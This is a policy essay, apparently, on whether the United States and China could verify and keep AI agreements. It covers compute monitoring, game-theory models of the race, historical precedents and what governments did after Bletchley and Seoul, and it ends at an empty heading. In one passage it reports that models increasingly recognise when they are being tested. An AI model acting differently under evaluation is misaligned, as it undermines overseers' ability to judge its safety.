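In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a state might be able to hide a site even if it held the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. In a 2025 report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres.

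Inspectors at a declared site would want to know what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to find out: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Inspectors could also rerun parts of a training run to check the result the developer reported. These technical methods need much more research, and until that research is done, a determined state could probably get around them. Whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and spying are available now, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

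Once inspectors know which model a developer is using, they can run agreed safety tests on it or check the developer's results. But a low score shows only that the model passed that test, so governments would still have to agree that the test measures the danger they are worried about.

Research is the hardest activity to monitor. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the technical advances used in two major models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those advances with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing power, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers advancing the frontier eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. Scher lists 28 measures that might help, including resident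 auditors and code reviews by AI, though some are not ready for use. He helped draft a proposed treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, so he has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty of monitoring research.

On this evidence, the United States and China could monitor a limit on very large training runs much more easily than a ban on research. Political obstacles may still prevent such a limit before technical ones do, since both governments would have to admit outsiders to some of their most secret and valuable facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside legal and sovereignty problems, and do not examine how the two governments would check each other's domestic enforcement.

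### Which game are the United States and China playing?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which governments care about power relative to their rivals. Each state values its own AI capability and loses something from every gain its rival makes, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure. Defeat by a more capable opponent is also an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a future one. American politicians often make similar arguments. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that rushing AI safeguards into law would mean losing the race to China, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

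This argument is strong if a lead in AI brings lasting military or economic dominance. But the formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* leaves out the harm a disaster would do to the winner, so it cannot show that this harm is too small to matter.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence could start a war, produce a system that nobody can control or upset a country's own political order. If these dangers are large enough, the race is an assurance game, in which neither state wants to win and each continues only because it fears that the other will. Martin and Kelly likewise argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

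Some company leaders have expressed the same preference. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh report.

A bleaker possibility is what game theorists call deadlock, in which both states prefer a race to mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used payoffs of this kind, giving each player 2 points when both raced and 1 when both played safe. Over the whole experiment, two players who always played safe could expect 59 points each, while two who always raced could expect 68 each before accounting for their chance of losing everything. Racing together was therefore worse once that chance exceeded about 13%. If both governments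 think the danger is below their own equivalent of that figure, verification won't help, because neither wants the agreement that inspectors would check.

These readings differ mainly over the size of the shared danger. Suppose each state in the prisoner's dilemma expects to lose *x* points if either races. Racing alone is then worth 4 − *x*, which is less than the 3 points from mutual restraint if *x* is greater than 1. The game becomes an assurance game, in which restraint is worth at least as much as racing when the probability that the rival restrains itself is 1/*x* or more. That threshold is two-thirds for a danger of 1.5 points and one-third for a danger of 3 points.

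Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume, based on expert surveys, that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, *x* exceeds 1 if a government believes it would lose more than about seven times as much from a catastrophe as it would gain from racing alone. In their more detailed model, a race is most likely when two rivals are nearly level. If the leader is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other state races to catch up. They conclude that the scope for a moratorium on superintelligence currently appears limited. This is a significant concession, because two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.

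The two governments may also disagree about *x*. Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, while Donald Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" in September. If one government thinks the danger is small, it will race, and the other's best response is to race too. China's actions also do not clearly show that it is waiting for a partner. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Beijing regards calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Public statements from both capitals about the overall pace of development fit a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock better than an assurance game.

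A declaration could still matter without increasing trust. If a joint scientific assessment persuaded both governments that the danger was greater than they had thought, each would need less confidence in the other to find restraint worthwhile. The report that ministers commissioned at Bletchley could have this effect if leaders believe it.

Cooperation is more likely on narrower dangers. Neither government gains if terrorists acquire a model that can attack power grids, or if an AI accident looks like a deliberate attack by the other side. For this reason, the Indian Express opinion column *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* (2026) describes warnings about serious incidents as the most feasible form of cooperation. Warning a rival about an accident may reveal an embarrassing weakness, but it doesn't require either country to slow down, and the sender usually has no reason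 to want a false warning believed.

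## What non-binding agreements achieved in other fields

The closest precedent for a non-binding AI agreement between the United States and China is their 2015 agreement to stop hacking companies for commercial gain.

### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Obama announced a "common understanding" that neither the US nor the Chinese government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets and give its own companies an advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, so each side could go on hacking the other's government and armed forces. Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* lists three further promises: to respond promptly to requests for help with malicious cyber activity, to work on international norms, and to set up a high-level dialogue. According to the Congressional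 Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, officials in that dialogue would meet twice a year to review how well each side was responding to these requests.

The United States had been increasing pressure on China for more than a year. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Barack Obama authorised sanctions on people and organisations behind serious cyberattacks. Shortly before Xi's visit, newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing to sanction Chinese companies, and Obama told business leaders that Beijing would learn this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset". *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015) reports that he renewed the threat of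 sanctions even as he announced the understanding.

The best public measure of what followed is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, an American security company that owned Mandiant, which had exposed a Chinese army hacking unit in 2013. The report covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. FireEye found 262 break-ins between early 2013 and May 2016, 182 of them in the United States. More than 70 break-ins were active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The monthly figures probably overlap, because a break-in that lasted several months would count in each.

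Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that this spying had fallen 90% in two years and that China appeared to be keeping its promise. But FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, about 15 months before China made the promise. Activity dropped again just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity.

The timing of the decline fits the May 2014 indictments better than the understanding. It also fits changes inside China, where Xi was centralising the armed forces' cyber units and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Those changes could have stopped much of the freelance hacking without any American pressure. FireEye credited Xi's reforms, public exposure and US pressure together, and treated the understanding as one event among many. Its analysts found no sign of the coordinated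 change in the groups' behaviour that one might expect if Beijing had issued a single order to stop. FireEye's Kevin Mandia named the threat of sanctions as one of the causes in NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*.

FireEye's data was also incomplete, because it came largely from its own customers and better hackers are harder to detect. Thirteen groups went on breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the understanding. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms connected with semiconductors, although FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group collected files on navigation software, which could help either an army or a business. The promise covered only theft for commercial advantage, so an outsider could not prove a breach without knowing what the thieves did with the files. In June 2016 a senior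 American official was still not ready to say that China was fully complying.

In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking companies around the world in association with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the hacking violated China's 2015 commitment. Prosecutors said one of the hacking campaigns began around 2014, so some of the hackers may never have stopped. The United States had also imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods that year, partly over technology theft, which gave China less reason to avoid further punishment.

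The understanding therefore probably did not start the decline in hacking, though it may have helped prolong it. It also gave American officials an agreed standard to cite when they accused China of breaking its word.

### Voluntary pledges at the Nuclear Security Summits

Obama used a different approach to keep highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the essential materials of a nuclear bomb, away from terrorists. He convened a summit in Washington in April 2010, and three more followed in Seoul (2012), The Hague (2014) and Washington (2016). Fifty-three countries took part over the series. Leaders agreed a joint communiqué each time, as at the AI summits, but the Americans also encouraged each leader to bring a "house gift", a specific step their country would take. From 2012, groups of countries added joint pledges called "gift baskets".

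Governments kept most of the pledges they made at the first three Nuclear Security Summits. *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation* (Cann, 2012) found that they had completed about 80% of the first summit's pledges by February 2012. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) puts the figure at more than 90% by the Seoul summit in March 2012. It counts 60 pledges, while the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* counts 67, so the higher figure may partly reflect a different list. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2016) reports that countries made more than 260 national pledges at the first three summits and had carried out over three-quarters of them.

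Estimates of how much material countries removed or destroyed vary more. Cann and colleagues put the amount at over 1,500 kilograms up to January 2016, while Tobey (2016), in *Descending From the Summit*, put it at more than three tonnes. The White House described the total as enough for over 150 nuclear weapons. Japan's removal of more than 500 kilograms, completed in time for the last summit, explains only part of the difference between the two estimates. The number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015.

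Some of this would have happened without any summit. Britain received credit for a nuclear terrorism treaty it had ratified seven months before the first meeting. New Paradigms Forum's *Looking Ahead to the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit* warned against giving the 2010 summit too much credit, because removing uranium had been a US priority for years. American programmes had moved nearly two tonnes of material to secure storage by the end of 2008. Tobey, who had helped run them, noted that the number of research reactors switching to safer fuel fell from 18 in one five-year period to nine in the next, when most of the summits took place. Technical obstacles were part of the reason.

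Even so, the summits probably brought many projects forward. Tobey found that several had been waiting for final approval, mostly for bureaucratic reasons, and that the date of a summit gave officials a deadline. Gary Samore, who managed the first two summits for Obama, said leaders wanted "some tangible achievements to display". Ukraine pledged in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium and had done so by 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea. The pledges also strengthened binding law. When the summits began, only 18 participants had ratified a 2005 amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material. Another 26 ratified it after pledging to, and it came into force in May 2016.

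Accountability developed more slowly. Before the 2012 nuclear security summit in Seoul, governments rejected a common reporting template, and some objected to reporting on non-binding promises at all. But more than 90% of them published progress reports in 2012 and 2014. China joined no "gift baskets" (joint pledges by groups of countries) at the first three summits, but in 2016 it signed one that committed governments to follow international security guidance and host periodic reviews by foreign experts.

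Tobey's explanation for this success makes it a limited guide to AI. A country that guards its uranium better is safer even if no other country does the same, and it gives up no advantage over its rivals, whereas a country that slows its AI developers on its own may fall behind. The nuclear summits were also much less successful where governments saw a conflict with national security. Malin and Roth (2016), in *A New Era for Nuclear Security*, complained that the summits often picked "low-hanging fruit" and largely ignored the four-fifths of the material that belonged to armed forces.

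Russia, which held the world's largest stockpile, was the only invited country that refused to attend in 2016. It objected that the organisers were suppressing dissent and interfering in the work of international organisations. Its relations with Washington had also collapsed after Russia attacked Ukraine. Tobey called Russia's absence "a severe blow", because no pledge at the meeting covered Russian sites.

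Yet Russia continued some of its earlier work. After deciding to stay away, it helped to remove the last highly enriched uranium from Uzbekistan and remained co-chair, with the United States, of a group of more than 80 countries working against nuclear terrorism, according to the Arms Control Association (2016). Cooperation on security inside Russia had virtually ended, but mainly because of the wider quarrel. The boycott did more harm to the summits' legacy, because leaders handed their unfinished work to five international bodies and Russia could obstruct it in several of them. Laura Holgate, who had led the American preparations, later accused Moscow of trying to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018, *The Nuclear Security Summits*).

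### How citizens used the Helsinki Final Act

The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act in August 1975 mainly to gain acceptance of Europe's post-war borders. In return, it accepted passages on human rights, travel and the reunion of divided families, which its leaders did not expect to change how they governed. The Act required each government to publish the text, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full.

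In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a small number of other dissidents formed a group in Moscow to collect evidence that their government was breaking the Act and send it to the other signatories. Similar groups soon appeared in other Soviet republics. In Czechoslovakia, the protest manifesto Charter 77 cited the Act against the country's own government. The dissidents had no legal claim under the Act, but they could now ask their rulers to honour a text those rulers had signed and published.

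The signatories had also agreed to meet again to review progress. At the first review, which opened in Belgrade in 1977, the American delegation raised individual cases of persecution. The Soviet delegation called this interference, and the governments agreed only a short final document that said almost nothing about human rights. In 1978 a Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. The last free members of his group disbanded it in 1982, by which time the human rights promises had done more to expose repression than to reduce it.

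Later meetings produced much more. In Stockholm in 1986, governments tightened the Act's rule on announcing military manoeuvres, roughly halving the threshold to 13,000 troops and doubling the notice to 42 days. They also accepted inspections that the host country could not refuse. These promises were still political and not legally binding. In Vienna in January 1989, governments agreed on detailed human rights commitments and a procedure for any government to question another about a particular case.

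How much credit the Act deserves for this is disputed. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that it contributed to the end of communist rule by giving dissidents a legitimate cause and Western governments a reason to support them. But the Act cannot explain why the largest Soviet concessions came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, with an economy in trouble and his own reasons to seek better relations with the West. Its more certain achievement is that its text and review meetings survived a decade of Soviet resistance, so governments had something to build on when a more willing leader took power.

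### How often do governments keep summit promises?

Three well-known cases cannot show how governments usually behave. Researchers and students at the University of Toronto have tried to measure this more broadly by scoring the promises that leaders make at G7 and G20 summits. The United States belongs to both groups, and China belongs only to the G20.

The researchers break each summit's documents into separate commitments and choose a few to follow. They then search public sources for what each government did over roughly the next year. A government gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) gives the formula 50 × (*S* + 1) for turning a score *S* into a percentage.

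| | G7 summit, 2025 | G20 summit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments made | 148 | 174 |
| Commitments scored | 20 | 13 |
| Average for all members | 80% | 70% |
| United States | 73% | 27% |
| China | Not a member | 77% |
| Long-run average | 78% | 71% |

*2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the G7 results. The 80% average was lower than the scores for the four previous summits, which were between 90% and 96%. *G7 France* gives the G7's long-run figure, and *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026), which covers 447 assessments, gives the G20's.

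These percentages overstate the share of promises that governments kept, because unfinished work counts as 50%. A government that started on every promise and completed none would score 50%, and one that completed four in ten and started on the rest would score 70%. China's 77% came from full compliance with eight commitments, partial compliance with four and failure on one.

The United States fully complied with two of the same 13 commitments, partly complied with three and failed on eight. Joe Biden's administration had agreed to them in November 2024, but Donald Trump was president for most of the period the researchers assessed. The United States scored 73% on promises that Trump's administration accepted at the G7 in June 2025. The promises at the two summits differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an unenforced promise may not outlast the government that made it.

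### The selection problem

High compliance can also mean that governments promised very little, as George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They proposed judging an agreement by its depth, or how far it moves states from what they would have done without it.

A government that would cut its pollution by 10% in any case can promise a 10% cut and comply fully without changing anything. If it instead promises 30% and delivers 20%, it fails to comply but cuts pollution by twice as much. Since governments choose which promises to make, they will tend to choose those they expect to find easy, and researchers who measure only compliance will overestimate what agreements achieve. Downs and his colleagues added that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because governments gain more by cheating on them.

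The Toronto scores are open to this objection at two stages. Leaders choose what to promise, and the researchers then favour commitments that they can measure and that governments can at least partly carry out within a year. In *G7 France*, Dobson found that high compliance on development consistently came from "low-cost actions directly within leaders' control". In the 2025 G7 results, members averaged 81% on a promise to "reiterate our commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East", but 31% on a promise to produce a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, which none fully kept. The roadmap was much easier for outsiders to check, and harder for governments to claim credit for without doing the work.

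Downs and his colleagues were answering a more optimistic school led by the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. That school holds that states usually mean to keep their promises, and that most failures come from unclear wording or a lack of money, skill or time. The nuclear summits support this view, because deadlines and technical help enabled governments to finish work they already wanted to do. The cyber understanding fits the pessimists' view better, because China agreed under threat to give up something valuable, and the US government later accused it of cheating.

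Helsinki fits neither view neatly, because Soviet leaders misjudged the consequences of signing. In 1975, the human rights passages seemed to require almost nothing of them. Those passages became a political burden only when dissidents and foreign governments began to quote them. Because of selection, a high compliance rate is weak evidence that a promise worked, but a promise that seems easy at signing may become harder to keep.

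### Conditions behind the better results

The three cases had several features in common, though to different degrees.

| Condition | Cyber understanding | Nuclear summits | Helsinki Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific pledges | One banned act, but with a motive that is hard to prove | Many, chosen by each country | Exact on manoeuvres, loose on human rights |
| Repeated review | Talks twice a year | A summit every two years | Follow-up meetings at irregular intervals |
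| Outside monitoring | Security companies | Research groups, using governments' own reports | Dissidents and foreign governments |
| Credible threat | Sanctions and criminal charges | Embarrassment only | Public criticism |

Specific pledges helped because others could check whether a government had kept them, for example by confirming that a shipment of uranium had left the country. Kirton's review of G20 research links higher compliance to specific wording on health and on reform of the international financial institutions, and to short deadlines on climate. These are correlations, and governments may write more specific pledges on subjects where they already plan to act.

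Outsiders could monitor these agreements without an international inspectorate. FireEye sold security services, and Orlov's group had little more than typewriters and contacts among foreign journalists, but both could observe the conduct they were monitoring. Outsiders cannot observe an unreleased AI model in the same way unless its developer or government gives them access.

Threats mattered most when a government had promised to give up an advantage over a rival. Countries at the nuclear summits needed no threat because they gained from keeping their own pledges. China probably needed a stronger reason to stop stealing trade secrets, and the United States, which was threatening sanctions, had already shown it would act when it indicted Chinese army officers. Such threats work only while the other side still has something to lose and believes it can avoid the penalty by complying.

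Repeated review kept officials working on promises they might otherwise have neglected. The governments at Bletchley Park also planned further meetings, but they made few pledges specific enough to review. Even good pledges have less effect when the meetings stop. Less than two years after the last nuclear summit, Holgate wrote that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised.

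## What governments did after signing the AI declarations

Governments have kept most of the promises they made at Bletchley Park and Seoul to build testing bodies and commission research. They have not produced the shared thresholds for severe risk that ministers in Seoul hoped to propose by February 2025. Some of what they did was already under way when they signed, so the declarations were only partly responsible.

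### The institutes and their tests

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. The British institute grew out of a taskforce the government had set up in April 2023, and started with £100 million. The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. By November 2025, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, India and Australia had opened or announced their own.

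These institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models. In April 2024 Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures. Later that year the American institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. The British and American institutes then jointly tested a new model from each company.

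Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI, the American testing body, had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can also measure capabilities the safeguards would block. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the scheme included all five leading American developers.

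This is the clearest case of governments carrying out what a smaller group, without China, planned at Bletchley, which was to build their own capacity to test models before and after release. But the American scheme is voluntary, and the total of 40 doesn't show how demanding the tests were or whether any company delayed or changed a model because of them.

### New names and narrower missions

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Observers took the change to mean that the institute would not work on subjects such as biased algorithms and freedom of speech.

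The American changes went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) explains that the original institute's mission was to advance the science of AI safety with academics and civil society. CAISI became industry's "primary point of contact" with the government.

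In October 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the Trump administration's new term for AI. NIST's page of the same name lists its duties. It evaluates "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and compares American systems with those of adversaries. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and works for American dominance of international standards. The page does not mention loss of control, which the United States had recognised as a danger in both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement.

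Tom's Hardware judged in May 2026 that the centre's core function had largely stayed the same despite the change in rhetoric. That is a fair description of the testing, which continued inside the government, but the public has since learned less about the results. Weeks later, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

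In November 2026 AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* said that the centre had no permanent head and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. AP also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The halt was only partial, as the centre has published an assessment of a Chinese model that came out in mid-June, and later in November it issued draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means the extra ability someone gains by using an AI system.

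The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secret tests under unpublished rules may make models safer, but other governments, including China's, have little reason to believe that the tests work.

### A network without China

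The leaders who met by video for the Seoul summit agreed to link their institutes in a network, which began work in November 2024. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists its ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. All of them except Kenya had joined the Seoul agreement. Germany and Italy also joined it but are not separate members of the network.

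In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, described the change as part of a wider trend. The new name describes the members' work fairly well. In July 2025, for example, they ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity problems.

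The network completed its first guidance document in 2026, two years after ministers in Seoul said they would work together on testing guidelines. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the network's advice to outside evaluators, which is to decide what a test is for before choosing it, keep the settings and scoring comparable, and keep proper logs. Evaluators are also advised to work at drawing out a model's full ability, since a badly designed test can make a capable model look harmless. Such guidance could help governments rely on one another's results, but it does not define a dangerous result or recommend what a government should do about one.

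Under the Seoul agreement, institutes would also share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents", according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. They may do some of this in private, but there is little public evidence of a joint system for monitoring incidents. Most countries would have little to contribute to one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

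China has never belonged to the network. Its nearest equivalent to a national institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing research institutions that presented itself to foreign counterparts around the time of the Paris summit. China also has the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), whose head, Zeng Yi, co-led the World Internet Conference report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. Contributors to the report included Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution.

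The report recommended that countries coordinate their safety evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence, which is close to what the network already does without China. Chinese researchers therefore seem willing to discuss the same technical problems, and they already work with Western colleagues outside official channels. The American centre's mission is a larger obstacle, because a body that assesses "adversary" systems for hidden backdoors is unlikely to welcome China as a partner in designing tests.

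### The International AI Safety Report

China has had a formal role in the scientific report that ministers commissioned at Bletchley. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit, as the Seoul ministers had wanted. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed a year later. Two shorter updates came out in between because the field was moving quickly.

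Yoshua Bengio chairs a team of more than 30 writers, with staff support from Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, his research institute in Quebec. Specialists outside the team review early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior scientific advisers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers consider these comments but have the final say. They recommend no policies, so a government can support the report without accepting a particular law.

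The European Union, the OECD, the United Nations and 29 countries, including China, nominated panel members for the 2026 edition. Two Chinese computer scientists from Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were also among the senior advisers.

The United States did not nominate anyone. The 2025 edition had named the US Commerce Department, but Bengio confirmed that the American government declined to back the 2026 text after commenting on earlier versions. The department did not explain why. It may have disliked the findings or simply been pulling back from international projects, as it was doing elsewhere that winter. Researchers from Stanford and MIT still helped to write the report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. But the report no longer had the American government's agreement that it was a fair account of the evidence.

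That loss matters because a shared assessment could make restraint look more worthwhile to both powers. The 2026 edition contained evidence that might have done so. It reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also found that testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often recognised when they were being tested. The second finding is a problem for the institutes because testing is their main contribution.

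There is little evidence that governments have used the report to make policy. Ministers from Britain and India praised it in their forewords, but this did not commit their governments to act. The expert group that advised California's governor on frontier AI in 2025 cited the first edition, and California then passed a law on the subject, but the group drew on many other sources. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said the slow progress on managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He did not expect treaties from the New Delhi summit that month, though he thought such meetings helped informal coordination. The report has probably affected how officials and researchers describe the risks more than what any government requires.

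### The missing thresholds

The Seoul ministers' most specific promise was only an ambition to develop proposals before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. The proposals would cover thresholds for severe risks and the capabilities that could create such risks.

Press coverage, such as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, made this sound more definite. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and other organisations did some preparatory work afterwards, starting working groups and asking the public for ideas. But in January 2025, weeks before the deadline, a consultation by the Future Society, a non-profit, still called for the Paris participants and the network of institutes to supply concrete thresholds, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

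Almost a year after the deadline, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that nobody had published an authoritative and generally accepted set of risk thresholds. Officials may have exchanged drafts in private, but neither of the summit declarations that followed shows any sign of it.

Companies filled part of the gap by setting their own thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a technical workshop, describes these as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. A typical capability threshold might be crossed when a model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The threshold doesn't specify how likely an attack would then be or how many people it might kill, and two companies can reasonably disagree about what counts as "substantial". Such a risk is hard to quantify because there are few past cases.

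The ministers had given themselves nine months for a difficult task, which could excuse a late or partial proposal. Politics more likely explains why governments stopped mentioning the subject. The United States changed government three weeks before the deadline, and France, the next host, had other priorities. Experts in both camps still support capability thresholds. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference report recommended setting them before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

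### Promise by promise

The table covers the main government promises from the two summits. "Unclear" means that the public record is too thin to judge.

| Promise | Where | What happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet again in 2024 | Bletchley | Seoul summit, May 2024 | Kept |
| Build public capacity to test models | Bletchley, allies only | Several institutes, with very unequal budgets | Partly kept |
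| Share test results with other governments where appropriate | Bletchley, allies only | Some joint tests; little public information on sharing | Unclear |
| Produce a scientific report on frontier AI | Bletchley | First full edition, January 2025 | Kept |
| Support further editions | Seoul, ministers | Second edition, February 2026, without American backing | Partly kept |
| Form a network of institutes | Seoul, leaders | Ten members since November 2024 | Kept |
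| Monitor AI incidents through the network | Seoul, leaders | No visible joint system | Unclear |
| Work on common testing guidelines | Seoul, ministers | First guidance document, 2026 | Kept |
| Develop proposals on severe-risk thresholds before Paris | Seoul, ministers | No agreed proposal | Dropped |

China made only two of these nine promises, to meet again and to support the first report, and kept both. The United States made all nine. This is roughly what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have predicted from their work on compliance. Governments kept the promises to meet, write and build, which required little of them and which many wanted to do anyway. They dropped the one promise that would have given outsiders a standard for judging when a government had failed to act.

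### What the declarations caused

Several changes that people credit to Bletchley were already under way. Britain's taskforce was six months old when the summit opened, and Joe Biden had already issued his executive order. His administration announced the American institute on the day of the Declaration. Governments made these decisions before they signed the Declaration, so it cannot have caused them. The approaching summit may well have influenced them, though, as Ciaran Martin, the former British cyber security chief, believed.

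Summits more clearly affected the timing of later announcements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three purposes for summits: sharing evidence, harmonising national rules and providing a "hook" for such announcements. Leaders at the nuclear security summits had also wanted something to announce there. Singapore turned an existing research centre into its AI safety institute in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. Canada and South Korea opened theirs in November 2024, as the international network of these institutes was starting, and France created its own ten days before hosting the Paris summit. Without the summits, some of these countries would probably have set up an institute eventually, but it seems less likely that so many would have chosen the same model within about two years.

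The Seoul summit had more influence on the network itself. Britain and the United States had already agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing, so some cooperation would have existed without the summit. The leaders' agreement extended that cooperation to countries such as Japan and Singapore, and later Kenya.

The scientific report is the strongest case of a summit causing something new. Governments had no equivalent until ministers at Bletchley asked for one, and the UN did not create a comparable panel until 2025. The report is also the only major product of the summits that depended on both the United States and China being in the group that commissioned it. The institutes and the network grew out of arrangements among allies and would look much the same if China had not attended.

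Later events in Washington show the limits of this influence. The declarations did not stop Donald Trump from revoking Biden's order after he returned to office in January 2025. American testing then expanded in 2026 for domestic reasons. Anthropic's Mythos model, which could carry out cyberattacks, had alarmed national security officials, and the day before the new testing agreements there were reports that the administration was considering compulsory reviews before release. These events can be explained without Bletchley. However, the government already had a small team that knew how to test frontier models, and companies were used to working with it.

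### Where summit language reached the law

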